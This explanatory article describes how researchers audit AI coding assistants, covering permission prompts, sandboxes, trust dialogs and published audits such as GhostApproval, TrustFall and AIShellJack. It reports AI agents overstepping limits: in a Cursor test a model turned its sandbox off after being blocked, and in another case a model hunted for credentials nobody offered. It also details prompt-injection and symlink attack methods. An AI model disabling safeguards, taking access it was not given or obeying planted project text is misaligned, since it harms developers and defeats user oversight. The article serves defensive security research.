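# How the security behaviour of AI coding assistants is audited

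## What an audit of a coding assistant measures

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to read, write and run code for a developer in an editor or terminal. Early products suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Current ones, among them Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, open files, run shell commands, install packages and fetch web pages, often on the developer's own machine and with the same access as the developer's account. They usually ask for permission before doing something risky. A security audit tests whether the user learns what is about to happen, whether the limits on the product's actions work, and whether the product waits for the user's answer before acting.

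The language model produces only text, some of which is tool calls, or requests to edit a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out these calls, shows prompts to the user and enforces permissions. A fault can therefore be in the model or the harness. The model may request something harmful, and the harness may carry out a request that it should have stopped or shown to the user first.

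### One request, from the keyboard to the disk

Suppose a developer downloads a project from a public repository, opens the folder in a coding assistant and types "set up this project".

A project folder may contain configuration that starts programs, so several products show a dialog when the user opens a folder, before the user types a request. The dialog asks for project trust, a one-time statement by the user that the folder's contents are safe to use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows one in interactive sessions whenever the user has not yet trusted the folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that a user in doubt can leave the folder in Restricted Mode in the editor VS Code. Gemini CLI has a similar dialog, but Google's *Trusted Folders* lists the feature as disabled by default. Trusting a folder also permits different things in different products. Microsoft's *Secure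 development with AI in VS Code* warns that once the user has trusted the folder, a project's MCP servers, separate programs that supply the assistant with extra tools, can start without a further prompt. Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for them.

The harness now sends the developer's request to the model, which responds with a call to read the project's README file. The model receives the README as more text alongside the request, and it may follow a sentence in the file as though the developer had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also lists issue descriptions, changelogs, error traces, web pages and the output of connected tools as places where such instructions can appear.

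After reading the README, the model requests a shell command that installs the project's dependencies. The harness compares the request with the user's saved rules. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt at this layer. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in a project file can change what the model attempts but not what it is permitted to do. The rules match the text of a command, so they may miss the same program started in a different form. For this reason, Anthropic does not call a rule that blocks a command a security boundary around the program.

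If no rule settles the matter and the session is in Claude Code's Manual mode, the user gets an approval prompt. Anthropic's example shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and four options, which are yes, yes without asking again about commands of that form, yes and switch to another mode, and no. The short description is an action summary, a term that also covers the account of an action kept in the record afterwards.

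In that other mode, an approval classifier, which is a second model, allows or blocks actions in place of the user. The user sees a notification when the classifier blocks an action, but no prompt when it allows one. Anthropic says that interactive Claude Code sessions have started in this "auto mode" since version 2.1.283, unless a setting or an account restriction changes that. The classifier's default policy allows installing dependencies that the project declares, so a developer who has configured nothing may never see a prompt about the install command.

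A sandbox acts later than all of these, while the command runs. It is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses a process can reach. In Claude Code the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and Anthropic notes that it covers shell commands but not the file-editing tools or MCP servers. The user mostly sees fewer prompts, because by default the harness lets most sandboxed commands run without asking. If a command fails inside the sandbox and the model tries to rerun it outside, a user in Manual mode gets a dialog with "unsandboxed" in its title. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network, because with an open network a compromised assistant could send private keys away, and with an open file system it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

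The package manager then downloads code, and packages can run scripts as they install. OWASP lists such scripts among the files that deserve the closest review because they execute automatically. The user or the classifier approved one line of text, but the installation may create thousands of files, start several processes and connect to outside servers.

### Three questions with observable answers

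**Does the action summary name the real target and effects?** The auditor compares the summary shown to the user or kept in the record with what changed on the machine. The two can differ when a file link makes one path stand for another, because the path in a dialog can be inside the project while the file it leads to is elsewhere. An auditor can easily test two claims in Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Code checks both paths and that the prompt names the real destination when a write in auto mode leads out of the working folder.

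Effects are harder to score than targets. No dialog can list every file that an installation writes, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which omissions count. Writes outside the project folder and changes to files that later run automatically would be reasonable candidates. The auditor also needs to compare the assistant's summary of its finished work with what it actually changed. OWASP reports that assistants routinely change files beyond the request and that reviewers focused on the request overlook those changes. It calls this the most common review failure with such tools, but gives no figures for the ranking.

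An audit checks whether the assistant's actions stayed within the permission boundary, which separates what it may do without asking from what it must ask for or may not do. The auditor needs the rules in force and a trace, which records the sequence of tool calls and the changes they made to the system. The boundary is harder to establish when a user has set limits in more than one way, such as by saving a deny rule and by typing "don't push" into the conversation. Claude Code's classifier treats the typed sentence as a reason to block, but Anthropic warns that this limit can be lost if the harness condenses a long conversation and drops the message. A push after that point would violate the user's instruction without violating any saved rule, so an audit should report whether it tested compliance with the user's instructions or with the saved rules.

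*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent manual checked mostly against Anthropic's documentation, describes the project folder's boundary as "a permission prompt, not a wall". A shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. If an auditor finds that the assistant wrote outside the folder, the finding is therefore incomplete until the auditor establishes whether anyone approved the command.

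Execution timing is the order in which an action is proposed, displayed to the user, authorised and carried out. The assistant fails if even one write, process or connection has a timestamp earlier than the authorisation. The start of a session deserves particular attention, because a trust dialog gives no protection if the project's configuration has already loaded. Google says Gemini CLI shows its trust dialog before loading any project-specific configuration. An auditor can check such a claim by adding a harmless configuration entry that leaves a timestamped mark, opening the folder, and looking for the mark while the dialog is unanswered.

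The audit also has to define first what counts as authorisation. For example, an MCP server may start after a VS Code user has trusted a folder, with no prompt about the server itself. The server started after authorisation if trusting the folder authorises everything in it, but before authorisation if each program needs its own consent.

A product can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a dialog might describe a file write exactly, but the assistant might write the file half a second before the user clicks to approve it. Only the timing is wrong, and a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not show that.

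### What the auditor fixes before testing

An audit result applies to the configuration tested. Soldani counted 63 notes on release-specific behaviour in the documentation pages his handbook cites, spread over roughly 160 releases of Claude Code. Defaults can also change between releases. On an Enterprise plan, an interactive session with no mode set started in Manual mode before version 2.1.283 and in auto mode from then on, so the same test would have measured a prompt for human approval on one version and a classifier on the next.

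The version number alone does not identify the product being tested, because Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, and in many sessions the classifier's review now runs there too, where the tester cannot see it. The auditor should record the date of each run, the model that produced the tool calls and, if known, the model that reviewed them.

Settings and extensions can distort a test without the tester noticing. When a tester chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. The next run in the same folder shows no prompt, and a careless tester could record this as a flaw. On an individual account without centrally managed settings, a "mod" (add-on code that runs inside Claude Code) can also approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

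The operating system determines whether there is a sandbox to test. Claude Code has none on native Windows. On Linux, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default instead of stopping, so the auditor has to confirm that the sandbox is active before crediting it with any protection.

A threat model defines which attackers and mistakes the product is meant to withstand. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of the research literature, provides a usable one for attackers. The weakest attacker can only place text where the assistant may read it, such as a public issue or a web page. A stronger one can also publish tools and extensions, and the strongest can also tamper with network traffic. None of them can alter the assistant's built-in instructions, intercept the channel between user and assistant,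 or reach the user's machine except through what the assistant exposes. Without a threat model, a tool maker and an auditor can agree on every observed fact and still disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. They are likely to disagree, for example, about whether a user who clicked "trust" on a hostile folder has accepted the consequences. Maloyan and Namiot's model doesn't cover harm without an attacker, so an auditor who wants to test for mistakes has to add them.

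Finally, an audit needs a record of events that does not come from the product. Soldani calls the assistant's own account of its work "the least reliable artefact it produces". The harness keeps better records than the model, and Claude Code can export its permission decisions for inspection, but a log written by the harness cannot establish whether the harness itself went wrong. Some of the built-in records also have known gaps. Claude Code's checkpoints, which let a user undo edits, do not track files changed only by shell commands. A plain diff in the version-control system Git omits the contents of new files and cannot show anything outside the repository.

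An independent record of file-system changes, processes started and network connections therefore comes from the operating system or from a machine that encloses the whole session. Snapshots of the disk before and after a run show what changed, but they miss any file created and deleted during the run, and they don't show the order of events. To work out when something happened relative to the user's clicks, an auditor needs a continuous log on the same clock as the record of those clicks.

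Reading the manual is no substitute for testing the running assistant. Although Soldani checked his handbook claim by claim, he wrongly wrote in the first edition that Manual mode could write only inside the project folder, and he corrected this in the second. He lists the gap between documentation and a running system as one of the limits of his method.

### Misses and false alarms

Classifiers, human reviewers and allow rules all decide which actions run, and all of them make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Engineers often call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, as does *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its approval classifier.

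In a hypothetical test of 200 actions, 20 are dangerous and 180 are harmless. The check blocks 17 of the dangerous actions and lets 3 run, so its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%. It also blocks 9 of the harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 9/180, or 5%. The miss rate is the less precise of the two because it is based on only 20 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

The mix of dangerous and harmless actions would be very different in daily use. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include 10 dangerous ones, and the same check would stop eight or nine of them along with about 500 harmless ones. Overall accuracy is a poor figure to report because a check that allowed everything would be right 99.9% of the time on that workload without stopping any dangerous actions.

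A classifier's miss rate covers only the actions it checks. In Claude Code, ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so a dangerous edit there gets past the product as a whole but isn't counted in the classifier's miss rate.

### Attack, mistake and overreach

The developer's request to set up the project could go wrong in several ways. Planted text in the README could steer the model towards an attacker's goal. Even with no attacker, the model could honestly mistake a shared database for a disposable test copy and alter it. If a login error stopped the setup, the model could try to help by searching the machine for another credential that nobody had offered it. Anthropic reports a case like this from its internal incident log and calls the behaviour overeager. It also names a further cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, but said when it published the design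 that it did not see this in practice.

Auditors need to test for the cause of a behaviour because the trace may look the same whether the model followed a planted sentence, made a mistake or overreached. A credential search, for example, is the same series of file reads whether a planted sentence prompted it or the model overreached, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Auditors can get better evidence by changing the task and running it again. If the behaviour stops once the auditor deletes the planted sentence, that sentence was the likely cause. If it stops once the model learns that the database is shared, the model had probably made a mistake. If it continues when the model has full information and no hostile text in view, the model is overreaching. Model output varies from run to run, so each version of the task needs enough repetitions to show a difference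 in how often the behaviour occurs.

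## Hands-on audits of shipped products

In a hands-on audit, researchers install a coding assistant as any customer would, open a project they built to expose one suspected flaw, and record what the assistant shows the user and what it does to the machine. They don't need the maker's source code or cooperation. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, is a useful example because it tried one kind of test project on six products and its results are relevant to all three measures. Wiz is a security company that sells software that detects the flaw, and Google, which makes one of the six products, agreed to buy Wiz in 2025.

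### GhostApproval: one test project, six products

A file in the test project was a symbolic link, or symlink, to a sensitive file outside the project. A program that writes to a symlink changes the target file unless it first checks where the link leads. Programmers have known of this danger for decades, and the standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as CWE-61. Some products asked the user to approve an edit to the link without mentioning the target file, so Wiz added a second class, CWE-451, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information.

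Wiz first saw the behaviour on 10 February 2026 and then tested other assistants. It sent its findings to the six makers between 12 February and 5 March. The last column of the table gives each maker's response up to publication. A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products.

| Product | What the prompt named | Where the write landed | Write before or after the user's decision | Maker's response |
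|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | No prompt before the write, then an Undo option | The file outside the project | Before | Fixed in language server 1.69.0; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | The link | The file outside the project | After | Rejected the report as outside its threat model; later versions warn |
| Augment | No prompt | The file outside the project | The user had no decision to make | Acknowledged the report; no fix |
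| Cursor | The link | The file outside the project | After | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | The link | The file outside the project | After | Fixed; CVE under assessment |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write; file name not reported | The file outside the project | Before | Acknowledged the report; no fix |

Google, AWS and Cursor released their fixes 12 to 14 weeks after hearing from Wiz. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 16 weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report. Wiz lists Windsurf and Augment as "In Progress" in its table but writes that both makers were silent after acknowledging its reports, so the label is weak evidence that a fix was coming.

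Augment also read files through a link without asking for permission. The researchers placed a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and asked about keys in the project, and Augment displayed the file's contents in the chat. The Hacker News left out that the credentials were fake when it covered the audit on publication, though the permission failure would have been the same with real ones.

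### Telling a gate from an undo button

Half of the products failed on execution timing. Amazon Q and Windsurf offered the user a button, but it could only reverse a write the product had already made. Augment offered no such button. The user can't tell from the screen whether a write has already happened, because "Accept" and "Reject" look the same in both cases.

An auditor can tell whether the button is a gate or an undo button by comparing the time of the file change with the time of the click. The simplest way is to delay the click. Suppose the dialog appears at 10:00:05 and the auditor doesn't click until 10:01:05. If a continuous log of file changes shows a write at 10:00:04, the button is an undo button. If the first write comes just after 10:01:05, it is a gate. The one-minute delay is long enough that small differences between the clocks don't matter.

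The auditor should then repeat the test and click "Reject". The log stays empty if the product has a gate, but shows two writes if it has an undo button: the original and the one that restores the old contents. Comparing the file's contents before and after the test would show no difference in either case. The file's modification time can also mislead, because it records only the latest change. After an undo, that time is later than the click, which makes it look as if the product waited for the user before writing.

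The Hacker News advises developers who have worked in an unfamiliar project to check the modification times of sensitive files outside it. This can show that a file changed while the assistant was running, but not whether the user had agreed to the change before it was made. The auditor has to log writes to the file the link points to, not what the editor displays, because an editor can show a proposed change without saving it.

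Writing an edit to disk before the user approves it is reasonable for ordinary source files. The user can look at the edit in place, run the tests and reverse the change if it is wrong. The design fails when another program may read the file before the user decides, as with files that the computer loads automatically whenever a terminal opens. Clicking "Reject" restores the file but can't undo anything that has already run.

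Fixing the link problem may not stop a product from writing files before the user decides. AWS's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes the Amazon Q flaw as missing validation of links that lead outside the workspace, and doesn't mention these early writes. Version 1.69.0 might therefore refuse to write outside the workspace but still write ordinary project files before the user decides, so a retest should check both.

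Sources differ on whether Cursor waited for approval before writing through a link. According to Wiz, the write followed a click on "Accept". The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), describes a write "without approval" when Cursor fails to work out where a link leads. Both accounts may be right, because they describe different conditions. Cursor's "after" in the table therefore applies to the case Wiz tested and not to every write through a link. The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits a second team, Cato AI Labs, along with Wiz.

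### What the model recognised and what the prompt showed

The researchers also read the reasoning that the assistants displayed as they worked. Wiz reports that in Claude Code this reasoning included the fact that the project file was really a sensitive one, but the prompt the user then saw read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Wiz treats this as its clearest example of a misleading interface.

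The evidence is a quotation that Wiz attributes to two different products. In the report's general discussion, Wiz attributes to Claude Code the statement that the file "is actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a program that runs commands typed into a terminal). In the product-by-product findings, it attributes the same sentence to Augment and a different one to Claude Code, "this is a symbolic link to the Claude settings file". Two products could produce the same sentence, especially if both used the same language model, but Wiz may also have put one quotation under the wrong product. A screenshot caption in the report supports the attribution to Augment.

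Press coverage doesn't resolve this, because the outlets drew on different passages. The Hacker News attributes the zsh remark to Claude Code, while ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* quotes the settings-file remark. The settings-file remark is safer evidence about Claude Code, since Wiz attributes it to no other product. The two remarks also refer to different targets, so they probably come from different runs.

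Wiz saw the same recognition in Amazon Q but does not quote it. Only Claude Code had a prompt that omitted what the model had recognised. Augment's remark appeared in the chat, where the user could have read it, but Augment then performed the write without asking.

The gap can arise without the model concealing anything. The harness builds the prompt from the path in the model's tool call. If the harness doesn't follow the link first, the prompt names the link, regardless of what the model wrote a few lines earlier. There are still two faults, because the model requested a write that it had described as reaching a sensitive file, and the harness then described that write incorrectly.

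The harness is better placed than the model to warn about the link, because it can work out the real path every time. A model asked to add a warning might miss the link on another run, and hostile text in the project might influence the warning. Wiz therefore recommends that products find the real path before they show a prompt, warn when it lies outside the project, and write nothing until the user has agreed. Wiz doesn't give the number of runs in which the model recognised the link. To measure how often the model's reasoning and the prompt differ, an auditor would need to save the reasoning, the prompt and the path actually written for each run.

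### The dispute over consent

Anthropic closed the report one day after Wiz submitted it, saying "This falls outside our current threat model." It explained that the user has to confirm trust in the directory before a session starts, and that the user in Wiz's test had also approved the edit. On this view, the user is responsible for both approvals. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, so a user who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to a change in another. Wiz called the matter a question of design philosophy and did not claim to have the definitive answer.

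There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. A developer who trusts a hostile project is likely to build it or run its tests, and either can execute the project's code with the developer's full privileges. A warning about links would not remove that danger, and a product that treated everything in a trusted folder as hostile could do little useful work there.

For this flaw, though, Wiz has the stronger argument. If trusting the folder had already authorised every write, there would be no reason for a second prompt asking the user to approve the edit. Since the tool does ask, the answer matters, and the prompt has to name the right file. The file that changed was also outside the trusted folder.

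Other decisions show what makers count as a vulnerability. AWS gave a CVE number to another Amazon Q flaw, in which project configuration could run commands, even though that flaw works only after the user trusts the workspace. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25724* describes a Claude Code flaw that let the product read a file through a link even though the user had denied access to that file, and lists 2.1.7 as the patched version. Claude Code broke an explicit rule in that case, whereas in Wiz's test it made an edit that the user had approved based on a wrong description.

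### Which versions of Claude Code showed a warning

Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 as the affected version and says versions from 2.1.173 work out where a link leads and warn the user. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February because of an internal review. These accounts conflict, since a tester using 2.1.42 should have seen the warning if it had worked in the edit dialog since 2.1.32. ITPro dates the warning to around the time of Wiz's publication, which fits neither Anthropic's date nor the earlier prompt changes that another team measured in May.

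Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the date of 2.1.32 and dates 2.1.42 to 13 February, the day before Wiz submitted its report. Its notes for 2.1.32 don't mention a warning about links. According to the notes for 2.1.49, dated 19 February, prompts about path safety now give the reason for the restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". The check may have arrived in 2.1.32 and caused a prompt to appear, but without an explanation until 2.1.49. That would be consistent with the bare question that Wiz saw, but not with Anthropic's statement that the dialog already contained a warning.

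The lack of a listed change in the notes for 2.1.32 is weak evidence that nothing changed, because Anthropic has left relevant changes out of other release notes. The notes for 2.1.7 don't mention the deny-rule flaw that version patched. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), an audit of links in six command-line assistants, found that Claude Code 2.1.128 showed no warning when a copy command wrote through a link to the product's own configuration files, and that 2.1.129 did show one. The notes for 2.1.129, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129*, don't mention the change.

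Adversa AI also found that the new warnings in 2.1.129 depended on the target. For the user's main Claude configuration file, the prompt named the real file. For one of the project's configuration files, it warned about a sensitive file but showed only the link's path. For a private key outside the project, the main prompt still gave no warning, and the name of the key's folder appeared only in the text of a second option. A claim that a version warns about links therefore has to specify the target and the tool that writes to it before it can be tested.

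A retest could settle the factual part of the dispute. The auditor would install versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32, 2.1.42, 2.1.49 and 2.1.173 with automatic updates off, and run the same project on each in the same permission mode. The project's links would point to a harmless text file, a Claude settings file and a shell configuration file, all on a disposable machine. If 2.1.31 showed a bare prompt and 2.1.32 showed a warning for all three targets, Anthropic's account would be right, and Wiz probably got the version number or test settings wrong. If 2.1.42 still showed a bare prompt for any target, the warning either didn't cover that case or didn't work.

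The retest might not reproduce how an old version behaved in February, because Anthropic can alter some behaviour from its own servers. It also could not establish why Anthropic made the change or whether Wiz's report played any part in it.

Anthropic has since made further changes to the boundary. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that version 2.1.160 prompts the user before writing to shell startup files, even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. Anthropic doesn't explain in the note how the setting handles a link inside the project that points outside it, which an auditor would want to test first.

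### TrustFall: what a trust dialog authorises

Anthropic's defence relies on the user's decision to trust a folder when opening it. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, tests what that decision covers in four command-line assistants. The test project contained configuration for an MCP server. The researchers recorded what each trust dialog displayed and what started once the user accepted.

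| Product | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI reports that in all four, the project's server started as soon as the user accepted. It ran as an ordinary program with the user's full access to files and the network, before the model had made any tool calls. In Claude Code, a settings file in the same project could approve the server in advance, so the user never saw the separate prompt for it.

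Claude Code shows a dialog with the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and an explanation that the product will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". An MCP server can reach any file the user's account can, so "here" understates what the user authorises. The summary was more accurate before version 2.1, when, according to Adversa AI, the dialog warned that project configuration could execute code, and also let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled.

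The dialog's timing was correct, however, since the server started after the click. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let servers start before the dialog until Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. Anthropic told Adversa AI that this difference matters because execution before the dialog violates the boundary, whereas the user has agreed to execution afterwards. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there and objects only that the dialog doesn't explain it.

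Adversa's best evidence comes from comparing how Claude Code handles two project settings. If a project's settings would switch off permission prompts, Claude Code shows the user a second dialog in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. It shows no such dialog when a project approves its own MCP servers, although those servers can run without any action by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the red dialog is an additional layer of defence. That may explain the difference, but users still get no more information about the servers.

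On build servers there may be no dialog. When Claude Code runs unattended through Anthropic's official GitHub integration, it has no terminal in which to show one. Adversa AI showed on its own test repository that the project's server started anyway and could read a planted secret. An auditor could call this unauthorised execution, or could decide that the person who set up the automated job had authorised it. The second reading is hard to defend when the job runs on changes proposed by strangers.

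The comparison between products has less support than the findings on Claude Code. Adversa AI gives a version number only for Claude Code, 2.1.129, and checked the other three products after Anthropic had replied. Gemini CLI's trust dialog is the most informative of the four, but it is off by default, so many users may never see it. Adversa's two audits are hard to reconcile on Cursor. *TrustFall* includes it among the products that start project servers once the user accepts the trust prompt. Less than three weeks later, Adversa AI described Cursor CLI as the only product that doesn't accept such servers without the user's approval. Perhaps Cursor changed in between, or perhaps Adversa counted Cursor's MCP-specific warning as approval the second time.

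Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the four dialogs similarly, but it draws on Adversa's research and interviews with Adversa's staff and does not include a second test.

### Browsers inside coding assistants

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes a 2026 audit by the company Forever Security of the browsers built into five products. The assistant uses these browsers to preview a project or read a web page. The researchers tested three rules that ordinary browsers enforce and found that each product broke one of them. The rules are that a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

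In OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a local page could read thousands of files across the whole disk, although the user had authorised the product to open only one. The user had to click a link that the assistant displayed, and then saw nothing happen. Codex had no check that confined a page to its project folder. The other two had one, but it didn't cover other code that the page could start. On the researchers' own machine, the test collected private keys and access tokens.

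GitHub Copilot failed differently, by letting a page supply a false address that appeared in both the address bar and the assistant's own list of open tabs. Because the user and the model received the same wrong information, neither could have corrected the other.

In an attack on Cursor, a web page hid an instruction behind a harmless-looking button. The model asked to run the command it found there, and the user approved with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the model turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. This last step resembles overreach more than prompt injection, even though an attacker's text started the sequence. Help Net Security adds that the attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time, but gives no success rate.

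Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that users have no real choice, because "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable". This is a plausible reason not to treat accepting the prompt as consent, but he offered no data on how often users refuse. By 29 October, neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix.

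### Makers' verdicts on reports

Forever sent its report to Anthropic on 23 July, and Anthropic declined it. A second company, Noma Security, filed a report on 24 July, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. Help Net Security reports both decisions but doesn't specify whether they concerned the same flaw. If they did, Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, perhaps because of how each team wrote its report or who read it. Otherwise, the decisions may be consistent. They are a reason to be careful with such verdicts, but they don't prove that Anthropic's are arbitrary.

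Vendors also decline reports for different reasons. Cursor declined the link report from Adversa AI because another researcher had already reported the flaw, so its refusal confirmed the problem. Google declined the same team's report because, it said, the user had explicitly approved the command. But Google had already fixed Antigravity after a report from Wiz in which the user had also approved the edit. The two reports concerned different tools, and Adversa's relied on an accurately named copy command with a hidden effect, but Google's stated reason would apply to both.

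Makers also change products without giving a verdict on a reported flaw, or after rejecting the report. Cursor patched the browser flaw three weeks after Forever's disclosure but never replied to the researchers. GitHub fixed Copilot's address bar before Forever had filed a report. After Anthropic rejected Adversa's report on links, Claude Code began to show more informative prompts.

A maker's verdict can therefore combine several judgements: whether the behaviour occurs, whether the threat model covers it, whether someone reported it earlier, and whether to change the product. Only the first is a fact about how the assistant behaves. In its initial reply to Wiz, Anthropic disputed whether the behaviour counted as a vulnerability, but not what had appeared on the screen. An auditor should record these judgements separately, along with the version in which the behaviour changed.

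Counting accepted reports would produce a misleading score, because it can make a company with a broader threat model look worse. AWS has a CVE number for commands that run after the user trusts a workspace, while Anthropic has none for the similar behaviour in *TrustFall*, which it considers outside its threat model. Counting makers can mislead too. Wiz says "the majority of vendors" treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own record three of the six had done so.

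Verdicts are still useful evidence of what a maker promises. Anthropic explained its trust boundary more plainly in its replies to Wiz and Adversa than in its trust dialog, and a buyer can use those replies to decide which protections to add.

### What one demonstration can establish

One successful run is enough to show a flaw in a named version under the tested settings. Others can repeat the run, and the maker can check whether a fix works.

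Wiz's results don't show how often users would encounter the flaw. That depends partly on the model and partly on the harness. The model may or may not attempt the dangerous action on a given run, while the harness usually handles the same request the same way each time. Suppose the model writes through the link in 30% of sessions and the harness always names the wrong file when it prompts the user about that write. Every such prompt is misleading, but users see one in only 30% of sessions. Wiz doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the model attempts the action.

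Such audits also do not rank products. Wiz rates the Cursor flaw "critical" and the Amazon Q flaw "high", although in the test Cursor waited for the user to click and Amazon Q did not. The number of published flaws also depends on where researchers spend their time. Adversa built its first link test on Claude Code and examined that product most closely in both audits, so it had more chances to find faults there.

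Audit reports tend to leave out products that pass. All six assistants in Wiz's audit failed, and the report lists no others, so GitHub Copilot's absence doesn't mean that it passed. Forever's audit involved five products and three browser rules, which make 15 combinations, but the account in Help Net Security describes only one failure per product. It doesn't specify whether the other ten combinations passed or whether the researchers stopped at the first failure.

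Showing that a product passes takes more work than showing that it fails. If a flaw appears in none of 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 1%, an auditor would need about 300 runs without a failure for each version of the product and each form of the attack.

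## Automated attack suites

Researchers automate attacks because few would run 300 trials of each by hand. An attack suite consists of a library of instructions or files to plant, a set of projects with an ordinary task for each, a program that runs the combinations, and a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. The suite produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. A hands-on audit can show that an attack works at all, while a suite measures how often a library of attacks works under set conditions.

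In a typical run, the program copies a project onto a disposable machine, adds one attack, starts the coding assistant and types a request such as "run the tests". When the assistant stops or time runs out, the program applies the success rule. For example, *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for theft by placing a fake secret on the machine and counting a success only if a stand-in for the attacker's server received it. Other attacks in these libraries are designed to map the machine, collect passwords, delete data, gain higher privileges or leave a way back in.

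### AIShellJack and "up to 84%"

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) introduced AIShellJack, the first large attack suite for coding editors. The suite has 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each instruction in a rule file, which tells an assistant how to write code for a project and which developers often download from strangers. They then asked the assistant to refactor the project according to the rules.

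The tests covered Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Both products could run any command without user approval. Each test ran once, for at most three minutes. Cursor's Auto mode, which selects the model automatically, was tested against all 314 attacks on five projects. Four other combinations of editor and model were tested against the same attacks on one of those projects.

| Product and model | Projects | Attack success rate |
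|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | Five | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor, Auto mode | One (TypeScript) | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same one | 76.8% or 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | The same one | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | The same one | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same one | 41.1% |

The "up to 84%" figure is for one editor in one mode, on whichever of five projects had the worst result. Liu and colleagues give two figures for Cursor with Gemini. The lower one is more likely to be right, because it and the other outcomes they list for that combination add up to 100%.

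The success rate also varied with the type of harm. Averaged over the five projects in Auto mode, it was 91.1% for attacks that gathered information about the machine and 55.6% for attacks that sent data out. There were 56 attacks of the first type and nine of the second, so a library with a different mix would have produced a different overall rate.

The success rule was loose. A program compared the commands the assistant ran with the expected ones, and counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected words matched, or if any match went beyond routine setup. Two of the researchers checked 339 randomly chosen results by hand and found the program 99.1% accurate at identifying successful attacks. They found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If that share applies to the 84.1% success rate, about 75% of attempts carried out the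 whole action.

These rates describe products from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026), a magazine-style article by the same team, repeats the rates for the same product versions without new measurements.

### One set of runs, nine success rates

Suppose a suite has ten scenarios, each a particular attack on a particular project, and runs each one ten times. In six scenarios (E to J), the attack never succeeds by any rule. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeed in each of the other four, and the resulting rates.

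| Success rule | A | B | C | D | Share of all 100 attempts | Share of 10 scenarios broken at least once | Share of attempts in the broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model issued the command | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| The harness ran the command | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| The harm was done | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

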